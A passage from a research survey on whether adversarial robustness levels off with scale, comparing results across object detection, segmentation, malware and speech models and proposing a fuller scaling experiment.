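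Better backbones raised robustness further on MS-COCO. The table gives AP50 at ε = 4/255. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are similar in size, but ConvNeXt-T is newer and was more robust as an ImageNet classifier, with 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50.

| Backbone | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, label attack | FCOS, label attack | DN-DETR, label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
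| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 32.0 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T with extra layers, smaller detection head | 56.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.8 |

The robust score rose by about 80% for all three detectors, and accuracy on ordinary images improved too. For the result in the last row, Li and colleagues moved computation from the part of the detector that predicts boxes and labels to the backbone, which reduced Faster R-CNN from 45 million weights to 38 million.

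The three detectors score similarly under attack when they use the same backbone, despite their different designs. Someone who compared only detectors with an ordinary ResNet-50 could have mistaken a score of 18 for a general limit.

The last change gained only about one or two points, but it was a minor adjustment, not a test of scale. Li and colleagues write that large-scale adversarial pre-training remains under-explored. Detection of small objects under attack still has much room to improve. On the stricter average over ten overlap thresholds, the best Faster R-CNN scores 7.8 on small objects under attack, while an ordinary one scores 24.3 on clean images.

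Li and colleagues found that a robust backbone also helped in panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. The standard quality score under attack was 20.6, compared with 15.9 in earlier work, even though their attack was stronger.

### Patches, textures and other attacks on detectors

Newer detection studies have found both attack saturation and ways to avoid it. In *PBCAT*, Li and colleagues varied the size of the patches used in training, then tested against printed patches carried by people (AdvPatch) and patterned clothing (AdvTexture and AdvCaT). The table lists AP50 by training patch size, which is the patch's side length as a share of the diagonal of the object's bounding box.

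| Patch size in training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 42% | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 57% | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

Increasing the size of the training patches from 28% to 42% barely improved the detector's performance against patches and worsened it against both kinds of clothing. The largest patches reduced performance further in two of the three tests.

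Training on better-chosen changes improved robustness where training on larger ones had not. Li and colleagues divided each patch into 64 pieces and kept half of them. Against AdvTexture, the detector scored 14.2 when they kept a random half and about 60 when they kept the pieces with the largest gradients. A detector trained only on faint noise scored 30.5. Attack saturation in this case reflects how the training attack used its budget.

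Changing the network can also improve robustness where a stronger training attack might not. Lébé and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinary SSD and one built from layers that limit how much a change in the input can grow. The table gives AP50 on PASCAL VOC under ℓ2 attacks five times as large as those used in training.

| Test attack | In training? | Ordinary SSD | SSD with limited layers |
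|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on labels | Yes | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| PGD on boxes | Yes | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | No | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Adding false objects | No | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Hiding objects | No | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Changing labels | No | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The new layers slightly reduced robustness to the attacks used in training but improved it against all the others, by up to 15 points. Robustness to unfamiliar attacks can therefore still improve after robustness to familiar ones has levelled off. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, train only on clean images and generate a new group of slightly different detectors for each video frame, so that an attacker can't prepare for one fixed model. They report that this generalises better than the adversarial training methods they tested.

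### Segmentation: two backbone sizes

Croce and colleagues ran the closest thing to a scaling experiment in segmentation. They trained UPerNet on PASCAL VOC with two sizes of ConvNeXt backbone, T (tiny) and S (small), for 50 epochs with five attack steps at 4/255. The columns show results for both sizes, starting from either an ordinary or a robust backbone.

| Measure | Ordinary, T | Ordinary, S | Robust, T | Robust, S |
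|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pixels, % | 91.9 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| Pixels at 4/255, % | 86.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Pixels at 8/255, % | 65.3 | 68.5 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Pixels at 12/255, % | 22.0 | 23.9 | 28.1 | 27.6 |
| Clean mIoU | 73.1 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| mIoU at 4/255 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| mIoU at 8/255 | 28.2 | 30.5 | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| mIoU at 12/255 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

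With ordinary initialization, the larger backbone improves both pixel accuracy and mIoU at 4/255 and 8/255. With robust initialization, it still helps at 4/255, but at 8/255 pixel accuracy falls by 0.7 points while mIoU rises by 1.8. The rise in mIoU suggests that the larger model does better on the less common classes, an improvement that pixel accuracy alone doesn't show.

These results can't establish that robust performance levels off. Two sizes are too few to fit a curve, each result comes from one model, and the models weren't trained at 8/255. Pixel accuracy at 4/255 also has little room to improve, because the best model is only four points below its clean score. ADE20K would be a better dataset for a scaling study, because the robust UPerNet model still loses 15 points of pixel accuracy under attack on it.

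Segmentation has also not had the work and data that raised the CIFAR-10 record. Croce and colleagues left several techniques from image classification to future work, including unlabelled and synthetic data and other training losses. Their PASCAL VOC training set had 8,498 images, while Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million samples of much smaller images. Labelling every pixel by hand is slow, so unlabelled data, which Zhai and colleagues argue for, may be especially useful here.

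### Malware: larger budgets that add little

The clearest evidence that robust performance levels off as training attacks get stronger comes from malware detection. Bostani and colleagues trained Android malware detectors with different limits on how many features the attack could change. Very high limits helped little or did harm.

The perturbation set may explain why. An image attacker with a larger ε can change every pixel more, but an attacker who can only add features to a program eventually runs out of useful ones, and a larger budget then has no effect. The harm may come from the less realistic training examples that a larger budget allows. Some of the variation is probably chance. The robust accuracy of the decision trees varied widely between bounds of 50, 55 and 60, so a trend based on only two bounds is unreliable.

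Lucas and colleagues found a similar effect in Windows programs. Training on attacks that could change 1% of a file's bytes protected about as well against attacks that could change 3% or 5%. By contrast, Croce and colleagues' robust-backbone image models lose most of their pixel accuracy at three times the bound used in training. A larger budget seems to help an attacker less when the attacker must keep a program working, although bytes and brightness levels aren't directly comparable.

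GreedyBlock later raised the best robustness of malware detectors from 67% to 83% with the same type of network, so the earlier limit came from the training method. Neither the 2023 study nor the GreedyBlock study measured robustness across a range of network sizes or amounts of training data, so they provide little evidence about diminishing returns.

### Speech: no scaling results

Nobody appears to have published a speech study that varies model size or the amount of data and measures robustness to strong attacks. The few results on attack strength are inconsistent.

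At Huq and colleagues' tiny perturbation bound, training with PGD instead of FGSM made almost no difference to the error rate under a 100-step attack. But mixPGD, which changes the loss that the training attack maximizes, reduced that error rate by more than five points. As with the patches in detection, changing the kind of training attack made more difference than searching more thoroughly.

At larger bounds, training tends to fail before robustness levels off. The speaker-recognition systems and the Kaldi speech recogniser described earlier both failed to converge when the training bound was too large. These failures limit what current methods can achieve, but they don't show that a successfully trained recogniser would gain nothing from a stronger training attack.

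### The missing scaling experiment

The table shows which kinds of plateau the experiments support. It omits stalled leaderboards because only image classification has enough models tested the same way.

| Task | Diminishing returns | Attack saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Shown for WideResNets on CIFAR-10; the 90% ceiling is an extrapolation | Not shown in the range of bounds and steps tested |
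| Object detection | Shown for training time with an ordinary backbone; better backbones still help | Shown for large patches |
| Semantic segmentation | Not tested beyond two backbone sizes | Not shown; five attack steps still beat two |
| Speech recognition | Not tested | Suggested at one tiny bound, for more attack steps |
| Malware detection | Not tested | Shown for large feature bounds; suggested for byte budgets |

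The missing experiment is a version of Bartoldson and colleagues' study for another task. For segmentation, researchers would need to adversarially train backbones of at least four or five sizes from one family on ImageNet, all in the same way. They would then train each backbone on several amounts of segmentation data, test all the models with SEA, fit a curve to all but the largest runs, and check whether it predicts the results of those runs. They would also need to count the ImageNet data and computation used to train each backbone. Otherwise, they could mistake gains from better pretraining for gains from more segmentation data.

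Malware detectors that use yes/no features would be a useful second case. If robust performance levels off mainly because attacks make images unrecognisable, malware detectors should have a higher ceiling, because the edits don't change a program's correct label. Researchers could directly count how often a malicious and a harmless program end up with identical features, which no such detector can tell apart. They would also need to test the models against an attack that none of them trained on, because otherwise the curve might only show how well the models learn to resist the attack used in training.
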